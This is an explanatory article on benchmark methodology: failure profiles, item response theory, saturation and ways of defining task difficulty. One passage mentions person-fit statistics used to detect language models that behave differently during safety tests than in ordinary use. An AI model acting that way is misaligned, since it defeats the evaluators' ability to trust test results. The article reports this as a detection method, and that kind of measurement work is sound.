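# Measuring AI capability by where and how models fail

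## Why equal averages can hide different failures

Researchers and companies measure what an AI model can do mainly with tests called benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a question or task, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug to fix. A grader, usually a computer program, marks each answer right or wrong. The share of items a model gets right is its headline accuracy, and leaderboards rank models by that one number.

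Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, describes the product of every AI evaluation as a table with one row for each model, one column for each item, and the result in each cell. This table is called the response matrix. The lab's matrix for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns, while its matrix for Terminal-Bench, a set of system administration tasks, has 128 rows and 89 columns. A model's headline accuracy is the average of its row. The average doesn't show which items the model failed, and that pattern of failures is the model's failure profile.

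### Two models at 70%

Suppose two models take a test of 100 items. The test's designers have sorted the items into 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard, based on the share of working professionals who can do them.

| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 100% (50 right) | 80% (40 right) |
| 30 medium | 60% (18 right) | 70% (21 right) |
| 20 hard | 10% (2 right) | 45% (9 right) |
| All 100 | 70% | 70% |

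A firm that wants to automate routine work, where every task is like the easy items, should choose model A. Model B fails one easy task in five, so if failures are independent, it completes ten easy steps in a row only about 11% of the time. Fifty easy items are enough to choose A over B for this work, but too few to show that A is dependable. Fifty successes in fifty tries are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 6%, and at that rate A would complete all ten steps little more than half the time.

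Suppose the hard items stand for something harmful, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, and a single success is enough to cause the damage. Model B is then much more worrying. If each attempt succeeds independently at the rate in the table, someone who tries five hard tasks has a 41% chance of at least one success with model A and 95% with model B. B's ten failures on easy items don't reduce this risk, because an attacker can discard failed attempts.

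A model's success curve plots its success rate against difficulty. Model A's curve starts at the top and drops steeply, while model B's starts lower and declines gently. The breakdown point is the difficulty at which a curve falls below a stated success rate. If the easy, medium and hard groups are equally spaced along the scale and joined by straight lines, A falls below 50% a fifth of the way from medium to hard, and B does so four fifths of the way, which makes B the stronger model by that measure. At a 90% threshold, A is stronger, because it stays above 90% until a quarter of the way from easy to medium, and B never reaches 90%. A breakdown point therefore means little without its success rate, and it should be reported with the curve's slope, which measures how fast success falls.

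### The tie belongs to the test

The two models tie only because of the test's mix of easy, medium and hard items. A leads B by 20 percentage points on easy items but trails by 10 on medium items and 35 on hard ones. The test has 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard items, so these gaps cancel exactly. A test with 20 easy, 30 medium and 50 hard items would give A 43% and B 59.5%. With 80 easy, 15 medium and 5 hard items, A would score 89.5% and B about 77%.

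*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this by describing a benchmark score as the model's success curve averaged over the difficulties of the test's items, with every item weighted equally. It also proves a bound on how far a comparison can mislead. The gap between two models' scores on the test can differ from the gap on the mix of difficulties one cares about by at most the distance between the two mixes times the fastest rate at which the gap between the models' success curves changes with difficulty. Models with similarly shaped curves are therefore fairly safe to compare on any reasonable test, but A and B are not, because the gap between them changes by 55 points from one end of the scale to the other.

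Real tests have more items at some difficulties than at others. Sun and colleagues analysed 25 popular benchmarks and found that ten would need their items to move by an average of at least a tenth of the whole difficulty range to be evenly spread. They acknowledge that an even spread is only a default for people who do not know which difficulties matter to them. A firm with routine work to automate does not need that default, because it knows which difficulties matter.

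Averages can still be useful. *Position* (2026), a paper on what it takes to call a model state of the art, accepts that picking the model with the best average is reasonable for many applications. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) describe a case from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. In the simplest of these models, where every item separates weak from strong test-takers equally sharply, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability, and knowing which items were right adds nothing. Two AI models with equal totals must then have the same expected success at every difficulty. A and B do not, so the condition fails for them. Truong and Koyejo recommend checking whether it holds before trusting any aggregate score.

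A model's results can also be uneven for reasons other than difficulty. Truong and Koyejo point out that two models with the same average may differ because one reasons well but recalls facts badly, while the other does the reverse. *Position* describes someone who chooses a model as a chemistry tutor by its overall score on a broad knowledge test and gets one that is weak in chemistry. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) compares model families and finds that, on some benchmarks, certain families succeed mainly on a few subsets of the items, while others succeed evenly across them.

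People outside the laboratory often cannot check whether models with equal averages fail in different ways, because results on individual items are not available for many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a common scale, uses average scores for this reason.

### What a success rate can mean

Model B's 45% on hard items could arise in two ways. B may solve the same nine items every time and never solve the other eleven. Or it may have a 45% chance of solving each of the twenty, so that its successes would fall on different items in a second run. If B attempted every item five times, it would still solve only nine in the first case. In the second, it would solve about nineteen at least once but hardly any all five times, because the chance of five successes on an item is under 2% (0.45 to the fifth power).

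Real models differ in this way. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from six benchmarks, generated several wordings of each with the same meaning, and counted how many wordings more than twenty models each answered correctly. They then compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, one model did better when a single correct answer across five wordings was enough, and the other did better when all five had to be correct.

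Part of that result is arithmetic. With two attempts, the chance of at least one success plus the chance of two successes always equals twice the average success rate. So if two models have exactly the same average, the one that leads on one measure must trail on the other by the same amount. The size of the reversals is therefore better evidence than their number. The gap exceeded two points in both directions in only 11 of the 118 pairs, but some of those gaps are large. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models from Meta, have averages within 0.1 points of each other on the knowledge test MMLU. Llama 3 is 10.0 points ahead when a model must succeed on all five wordings and 9.3 points behind when it needs to succeed on only one.

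### Saturation

Near-ties have become a practical problem because the leading models now get similar scores on many tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are also near the highest the test appears to allow. If the scores are that close but not near the maximum, it calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end.

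Akhtar and colleagues measure a benchmark's saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, the amount by which chance alone would typically move it. They use the result, R, to compute an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which they call high saturation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, for an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, for an index of 0.22.

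The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks. The index measures how tightly top scores bunch, using the best score so far as the ceiling. So LiveBench, whose maintainers keep adding new questions, gets 0.99 even though its leaders stood at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. The index also depends on a convention about noise. To keep very large tests from dominating, the formula treats a test of n items as if it had only √n, so MATH-500 counts as 22 items. With all 500, its index would fall from 0.92 to about 0.14, although the one-point gap would still be too small to pass a standard significance test. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band of the index. There is good evidence that top scores have bunched on many tests, but not for the exact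 share of tests that are saturated.

On MATH-500, the best model missed four problems and the fifth-best missed nine, so only five problems separate them. The hundreds of problems that all the leading models solve no longer help to rank them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a test distinguishes between systems mostly through items near the current frontier of difficulty, and that frontier moves. The few remaining failures are also poor evidence, since some come from faults in the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

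If a test is sound and covers its subject, scores near the top may mean that models have mastered the task. But buyers or regulators would be wrong to treat two models tied at 98% as interchangeable, because the models can each miss ten problems in 500 without missing any of the same ones.

### Thresholds and slopes before AI

Psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, has long faced the same problem. It took shape with Gustav Fechner's *Elemente der Psychophysik* in 1860. In a typical experiment, a researcher plays tones of varying loudness and records how often the listener hears them. The share of tones heard can't measure hearing by itself, because the researcher can raise it by playing louder tones. Psychophysicists instead plot detection against loudness and measure the threshold and slope of the resulting S-shaped curve. The threshold is usually the loudness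 at which the listener detects the tone half the time, and the slope describes how quickly detection goes from rare to nearly certain. An eye chart similarly finds the smallest letters a person can read reliably.

*Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* fitted curves to the responses of five people and five monkeys. The thresholds of the two species overlapped fully, but the monkeys' curves had systematically lower slopes. Comparing only the thresholds would have missed this difference.

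Educational testing drew on this work. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists Fechner among the field's founders, along with Alfred Binet, who studied child development, and Charles Spearman, who studied intelligence. In 1925, the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* described a way to place items scored right or wrong on a common scale. By the 1940s, test theorists were fitting the S-shaped curve of psychophysics to individual test items. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch added the requirement that a comparison between two test-takers should not depend on which items they happened to get. Truong and Koyejo treat this requirement as his main contribution. The tie between models A and B does not meet it, because the tie depends on which items the test included.

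Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made the case for applying these methods to AI in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*. They argued that benchmarks built around particular tasks offer no scientific basis for predicting how a model will do on untested tasks, or for explaining why it fails one item and passes another. They also warned against simply giving models the tests that psychologists wrote for people. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's answers, though it hardly affects a person's. The statistical methods may transfer, but researchers need new data from models to validate the items and estimate their difficulty.

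### Where, when and how a model fails

An average score combines three questions about failure that a fuller account must separate. One is at what level of difficulty the model fails, which the success curve and its breakdown point describe.

An average also hides the conditions under which a model fails. Model A scored 50 out of 50 on clean items in a test without disruptions. It may fail on the same easy invoice when the scan is blurred, when the instructions run to forty pages or when a tool it relies on returns an error. These conditions don't make the task harder by the measure the designers used to sort the items, so a curve of success against difficulty will not show their effect. A stress test measures it by worsening the conditions in controlled steps and recording how fast success declines.

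Models with the same average can also fail in different ways. If Model B's ten errors on easy items are scattered at random, running the task again and comparing the answers would catch many of them. But if they cluster on invoices in one foreign currency, B would repeat the same mistake on every run and the comparison would catch nothing. Errors also differ in severity. A blank field delays a payment by a day, while a wrong account number sends the money to a stranger.

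## Item response theory: estimating ability and difficulty together

Models A and B tied at 70% because of the mix of items in their test. Item response theory (IRT) is meant to remove the effect of that mix from the comparison. It estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale, using only the response matrix. The gap between the two predicts how likely the model is to solve the item.

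Most large school assessments, including the international PISA study, now rely on IRT, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Item Response Theory*. AI researchers have used it for about ten years. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, credits Lalor and colleagues with being the first, in 2016, to measure language-processing systems by IRT ability instead of accuracy. In 2019, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied IRT to classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues showed that estimates of difficulty and discrimination make leaderboards more reliable. Researchers have since used IRT to shorten benchmarks and to adapt them to each model.

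### From one parameter to four

Rasch's formula, the simplest in the family, gives each item one parameter, its difficulty b. A test-taker with ability θ solves the item with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% when it is two units higher and 12% when it is two units lower. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by about 2.7. If two models attempt the same item, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves exp(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the same for every item. So if the formula fits the data, it meets Rasch's requirement that a comparison should not depend on the items.

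The two-parameter formula adds a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply an item's curve rises:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a discrimination of a = 2, a model's chance of success rises from 12% to 88% as its ability goes from one unit below the item's difficulty to one unit above it. With a = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. A negative discrimination means that stronger models do worse on the item, which is often a sign that the item is faulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* describes a search of nine benchmarks for items whose results ran against the rest of the test. Experts confirmed that up to 42 of the 50 most suspicious items in a benchmark were invalid. The causes included wrong answer keys and graders that did not accept "$7.00" for "7".

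On a multiple-choice test, even a very weak model gets some items right by luck. The three-parameter formula therefore adds a floor, c, of about 0.25 for items with four options. A fourth parameter, the ceiling d, allows for items that even the strongest model sometimes misses, through a slip or a faulty grader. The full formula is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Setting c to 0 and d to 1 gives the two-parameter formula, and also setting a to 1 gives Rasch's. With a floor (c) of 0.25 and a ceiling (d) of 1, a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty (b) succeeds 62.5% of the time, so b is no longer the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues call the ceiling "feasibility" and use a neural network to fit all four parameters to items from 11 benchmarks.

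Adding parameters never worsens the fit to existing data, so analysts have to ask whether the improvement justifies the added complexity. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch formula on all eight. Adding a floor improved one standard measure of fit on only one benchmark, and adding a ceiling improved it on none. But the models in that study wrote free-text answers, which are hard to get right by guessing, so the result may not apply to multiple-choice tests.

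### Fitting the parameters

The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability it gives to the results that the models actually produced. With x = 1 for a right answer and x = 0 for a wrong one, it is a product over every cell of the response matrix:

L = ∏ P^x (1 − P)^(1 − x)

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if, once a model's ability is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Statisticians call this local independence.

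Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known at the start. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a method for estimating both that goes back to the statistician Allan Birnbaum. The analyst starts with rough abilities, such as each model's number of right answers, and finds the item parameters that make the results most likely. The analyst then holds those parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

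*Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE* explains that estimating abilities and item parameters jointly biases the item estimates, particularly the discriminations, because each new test-taker adds another unknown ability. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this bias by treating abilities as draws from a population distribution, usually normal, and averaging the likelihood over it. The analyst estimates the items first and the individual abilities afterwards. According to Chen and colleagues, the two approaches converge when the numbers of test-takers and items both grow large.

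The results determine only relative positions on the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because ability and difficulty enter the formula only as θ − b. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose an origin and a unit, most often by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average model in that study, and a new batch of stronger models would shift the zero point.

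To compare two separate fits, researchers need an anchor, such as a set of items that both groups of test-takers have answered. If the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.3 in one fit and −0.5 in the other, adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty in the second fit lines the two up, as long as their units match. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used pre-test questions as an anchor to put students who sat AI-written exams on the same scale as students who answered questions from standardized tests.

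### Equal totals and unequal abilities

The IRT formula determines whether two models with the same average score get different ability estimates. Suppose models C and D each solve three of five items whose difficulties are known.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Model C | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 3 |
| Model D | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 3 |

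The best estimate of ability is the value that makes a model's answers most likely. Under the Rasch formula, this is the ability at which the expected number of right answers, the sum of P over the items, equals the actual number. For three right answers out of these five items, the estimate is 0.59. C and D get the same estimate because only the total enters the calculation, which makes the total a sufficient statistic for ability. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that if success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, Rasch's S-shaped curve is the only one for which the total is sufficient.

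In the two-parameter formula, each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. The best estimate is the ability at which

Σ a·x = Σ a·P

where both sums run over the items. Suppose the discriminations of the five items, from easiest to hardest, are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. C's weighted sum is 2 and D's is 4, which gives estimates of 0.52 and 2.29. Reversing the discriminations, so that the easy items are the sharp ones, also reverses the order of the models.

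| Formula | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Two-parameter, hard items more discriminating | 0.52 | 2.29 |
| Two-parameter, easy items more discriminating | 0.82 | −1.39 |
| Three-parameter, all discriminations 1, floor 0.25 | 0.30 | no finite value |

When two models answer the same items, the weighted sum does not include difficulty, so IRT credits D's success on the hardest item only according to that item's discrimination. Difficulty matters when models answer different items, because three right answers on a hard test then imply more ability than three on an easy one.

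The last row of the table adds a guessing floor, which makes a right answer count for less when the item is far above the model's apparent ability. D missed two easy items, so lucky guesses are the best explanation for its three successes, and the likelihood keeps rising as the estimate of its ability falls. In practice, analysts add a prior, an assumption that extreme abilities are rare, which would give D a low but finite estimate. The same answers could therefore place D far above C, level with it or far below it.

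Model A solved ten more easy items than model B, while B solved three more medium items and seven more hard ones. If the items within each group have the same discrimination, the same arithmetic gives B the higher ability when three times the medium discrimination plus seven times the hard one exceeds ten times the easy one.

Breaking the tie does not describe how A and B differ, though. A is better on easy items and B on hard ones. In all four formulas, as long as discriminations are positive, a model with more ability has at least as good a chance of answering every item correctly, so no pair of abilities can reproduce this pattern.

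On real leaderboards, the choice between the Rasch and two-parameter formulas often matters less than this example suggests. Bulut fitted both to 166 runs of AI coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter formula fitted better, but the two formulas' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995.

IRT changes rankings more when models have answered different items. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight cybersecurity products facing six kinds of attack, with a third of the results missing. A weak product faced only easy attacks, while the strongest faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by their average scores gave a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while IRT recovered it perfectly. When Kang simulated another set of systems with no missing results, both methods ranked them perfectly. The cybersecurity simulation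 is close to a best case for IRT, since Kang generated the results from the same two-parameter formula that the analysis fitted, but it shows how large the error from averaging can be when weak systems are not given hard tests.

### Person fit

The Rasch formula gives C and D the same ability, but under it C's pattern of answers is about 400 times as likely as D's. At an ability of 0.59, the probabilities are 24% and about 0.06%. The ratio is the same at any ability.

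Person-fit statistics turn this into a warning sign. A common one, l_z, compares the log-likelihood of a test-taker's answers with the value expected at its estimated ability:

l_z = Σ (x − P)·ln(P/(1 − P)) / √( Σ P(1 − P)·[ln(P/(1 − P))]² )

Missing a nearly certain item or solving a nearly impossible one lowers l_z a great deal. On a long test, l_z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values below about −2 are unusual. C has an l_z of 1.0 and D has one of −4.4, although five items are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

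Models A and B each answered 100 items. If the easy, medium and hard items have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, the Rasch formula gives both models an ability of 0.61. A model with that ability should solve about 47 easy items, 19 medium ones and 4 hard ones. B solved 40, 21 and 9, which gives a person-fit statistic (l_z) of −4.2. A solved 50, 18 and 2, which gives an l_z of about 2, because its success rate falls more steeply with difficulty than the formula predicts. Person fit therefore distinguishes two models that have the same average score and Rasch ability.

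It does not explain the difference. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that in human testing such patterns can indicate cheating or careless answers, and they use l_z to look for models that behave differently during a safety test than in ordinary use. A model might also have seen the answers to some hard items in training, the easy items might have faulty graders, or B may simply have a gentle slope.

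Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo propose treating this as a property of the model. Their indicator, generality, measures whether a system is consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones. A pocket calculator is general in this sense, even though it fails on numbers too long for its display, but a calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be. The spread of a model's results cannot measure generality without taking difficulty into account, because the spread of right-or-wrong results depends only on their average. A and B therefore have the same spread.

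### Item information

A test does not measure all abilities equally well. Under the two-parameter formula, an item contributes information about ability equal to

I = a²·P·(1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of solving it. With a discrimination of 1, an item gives 0.25 units of information at that point but only 0.045 when the model's ability is three units above the item's difficulty. Doubling the discrimination multiplies the peak by four. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the sum of the information from all the items.

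Under the Rasch formula, C's estimated ability on the five-item test is 0.59, with a standard error of about 1.1. For a model with an ability of 4, the standard error would be about 2.4, because even the hardest item is too easy to provide much information about the model's ability. Saturated benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale.

### Do AI results meet the assumptions?

These calculations assume that one ability score is enough to describe each model. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding will beat a rival on some items and lose on others, however the analyst orders the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across their eight benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Multidimensional IRT estimates several abilities for each model, but it requires more data and more decisions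 about which abilities each item measures.

AI researchers can test this assumption more directly than psychologists can. A person who has seen a question once cannot answer it again as if it were new, so nobody can observe that person's probability of success on it. A model that keeps no memory between queries can attempt the same item a hundred times. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore proposes estimating each model's probability of success on each item and checking whether these probabilities fit a single scale. At a minimum, the models must rank in the same order on every item, apart from sampling error. The lab warns that even random data can pass this check if enough ill-fitting items are deleted. A benchmark that passes may still measure the wrong thing, such as how much of the test a model has memorized.

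Local independence fails when items share material. If ten questions concern one passage and a model misreads it, the formula counts the one misreading as ten pieces of evidence. Ten exact copies of an item would shrink the standard error of ability by a factor of about three without adding information. Checking whether items are still correlated after accounting for ability can reveal the problem.

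Models may not be independent test-takers, since many share a developer, a base model or training data. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, add that querying the same model repeatedly may reduce noise but does not create new test-takers.

The most serious practical problem is the shortage of test-takers. A school test may have thousands of pupils and fifty questions, but the response matrix for MMLU-Pro has 48 models and 12,257 items. A two-parameter fit has to estimate over 24,000 item parameters, each pair from only 48 results. Under the Rasch formula, the standard error of an item's difficulty with 48 models is at least 0.29, which is reached only when every model has an even chance of solving the item. If 45 of 48 similarly able models solve it, the standard error is about 0.6. With 1,000 models, the minimum would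 be 0.06.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied what this shortage does to the results. They took item parameters and distributions of model ability from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three IRT formulas, so that they knew the right answers. They then compared four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions:

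- marginal maximum likelihood
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores plausible parameter values by random sampling
- variational inference, a faster approximation
- a neural network of the type that Zhou and colleagues use

The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Tools that could handle them gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI, where a few strong recent systems may be far more capable than a cluster of older ones. Bulut reports that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well in this study.

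These results should make readers cautious about claims that a benchmark question is highly discriminating. An unrestricted fit assigns infinite discrimination to any item that happens to split a small set of models perfectly, with every stronger model right and every weaker one wrong. To test how well such estimates hold up, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each separately and picked the 25 items that looked most discriminating in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

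### Two theories of capability

Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue in *Position* that averaging and IRT differ in their theory of capability as well as in technique. A score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is, and most evaluators don't state theirs. Averaging belongs to classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus random error. Capability then means expected performance on this set of questions, and every question counts equally. IRT instead treats capability as a hidden trait that produces the answers, so two models with the same accuracy can differ in ability. Other options include cognitive diagnostic models, which describe a test-taker by a list of skills, each mastered or not, and allow for slips and lucky guesses.

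Jo and Wilson applied several of these theories to seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. Averages and IRT mostly ranked the models alike. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and IRT gave it a lower ability estimate on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder. This comparison requires the two tasks to share an anchored scale. The skill-based theories differed more sharply. One could explain failures at recommending films only by weak social reasoning. Another also included world knowledge and attributed much of the failure to it, so it gave the same models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

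They also argue that AI breaks an assumption common to all these theories, that errors are random noise. A model's answers shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding conversation. Benchmark authors usually write one version of each question in a consistent style, so the test will underestimate a model that handles that style badly. Adding more questions in the same style will not average out this error, but wording each question in several ways may help.

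Engineers might reply that a benchmark is only a quick check of whether a change helped, and that a simple average works well for this. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but point out that people also cite the same numbers as evidence of general progress or safety. Others hold that a measure should be judged by how well it predicts what happens in deployment, whatever theory lies behind it. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction is the final test and defend explicit theories as a complement to it. Their experiment shows that different theories can lead to different conclusions, but it doesn't show which theory predicts failures best. They propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators state what a higher score means, how the tasks relate to underlying skills, which sources of variation they held fixed and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

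### Checking the fit and separating model from scaffold

Analysts cannot fully fix the shortage of test-takers, but they can check how much it affects their estimates. Jiang and colleagues recommend treating the fitted estimates as true, using the formula to generate artificial response matrices of the same size, and checking whether fitting those matrices recovers the original values. Bulut ran 160 such simulations, modelled on a real leaderboard. Estimated abilities correlated 0.99 with the true values, and estimated difficulties 0.96. This check detects only estimation errors. It cannot show whether the formula fits real models' responses, because the artificial data are generated from that formula.

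Recording more than whether each answer was right can also improve the estimates. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.97 may both get a 1 in the response matrix. Takayama and Shimizu put the probability into the two-parameter formula as a fractional response, alongside right-or-wrong results from models whose probabilities are unavailable. In their simulations, adding models with fractional responses improved the item estimates more than adding the same number with binary ones, and adding noisy binary results to an already precise set could make the estimates worse. The method assumes that both kinds of response measure the same tendency, which is doubtful for models that reason at length before answering. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two testing procedures.

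For AI agents, there is also the question of whose ability the number describes. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, prompts and retries. Bulut therefore splits the ability of each run into three parts:

θ = model + scaffold + pair

The last term covers effects specific to that combination of model and scaffold. Across all 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pair for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold could hardly be separated. In the 35 runs where ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

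Even when the average share is small, the differences for a particular model can be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among the overlapping runs, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. An evaluator who had tried only that scaffold would have underestimated GPT-4o by a third. The split also does little to improve predictions. For pairs that had never run together, its predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 7.2 for averaging the same model's other runs.

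None of these refinements lets IRT estimate the difficulty of an untried task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that IRT cannot predict performance on items left out of the estimation, and that its parameters depend on the population of test-takers. IRT rates an item as hard because the models in the study tended to fail it. A company with a new kind of invoice to process would have to run a range of models on it before IRT could estimate its difficulty.

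## What makes a task difficult for a model

Item response theory (IRT) bases an item's difficulty on how models did on it. Researchers can also rate an item's difficulty before any model has tried it. They can ask people how hard it looks, or measure how many people solve it or how long they take. They can also list the demands the item makes, such as specialist knowledge, steps of logic or attention to detail, and score each one using a rubric with written criteria for each level. The same item can fall at opposite ends of the scale under these three definitions, and a curve of model success against difficulty changes shape depending on which definition is used.

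### Difficulty as model failure

The simplest way to measure difficulty by failure is to count the models that get an item wrong. A count gives a weak model's failure the same weight as a strong model's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, instead weight each failure by the competence of the model. A question's difficulty π_q and a model's competence π_m then depend on each other:

π_m ∝ Σ π_q / S(q), summed over the questions the model solved

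π_q ∝ Σ π_m / F(m), summed over the models that failed the question

The difficulty of each question q is divided among the S(q) models that solved it, and the competence of each model m is divided among the F(m) questions it failed. Repeating these two updates, with a constant added to every score, leads to a single stable set of values.

Defining difficulty by model failures is circular. This doesn't affect the calculation, but it does prevent difficulty from explaining why a model failed. If "hard" means that models fail an item, then "the model failed because the item is hard" means only that the model failed where others had. Failure-based difficulty can still predict which items other models are more likely to fail. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch formula to the results of thousands of models on public benchmarks.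 They then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which they had not used in the fit, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest items to the hardest.

The difficulty values also depend on which models are used to estimate them. Zhang and colleagues ran their method on 35,550 questions. With a pool of large models, 58% of the questions were classed as overly easy, while with pools of small or medium models, more than 30% were classed as impossible in each case. With the full pool of 30 models, fewer than 3% of the questions fell at these extremes. The order of the questions was more robust than the values. After 15 models were removed at random, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.94 with the old one.

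Luck can also distort the ranking. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite despite answering fewer questions correctly (20.2% against 30.5%), because it solved more of the hard ones (5.5% against 2.4%). Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would beat both models' scores on the hard questions, so the higher rank is weak evidence of greater skill.

### Difficulty for people

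People use their expectations of difficulty to decide which tasks to give a model and how closely to check the results. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. For most tasks, the researchers found a measurable feature that tracked how hard people expected an item to be, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted this feature to a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35.

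Success fell as this expected difficulty rose, so people could roughly anticipate where a model would struggle. But the models also failed on the easiest items, and no LLaMA model got 60% of them right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. A breakdown point at 50% success would miss the failures on easy items, because success there is above 50% but still lower than it should be.

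When earlier models failed, they often gave no usable answer, while larger models and those trained further to follow instructions gave a plausible wrong one. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Much of the earlier models' avoidance was text that did not amount to an answer rather than a cautious refusal, but users could see that something had gone wrong. Avoidance did not reliably increase with difficulty, as it would if models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong.

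Human checking did not make up for this. Zhou and colleagues asked a second group of people to judge the models' answers, and these people often accepted wrong ones. Such mistakes were rare only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, probably because anyone can verify those answers quickly.

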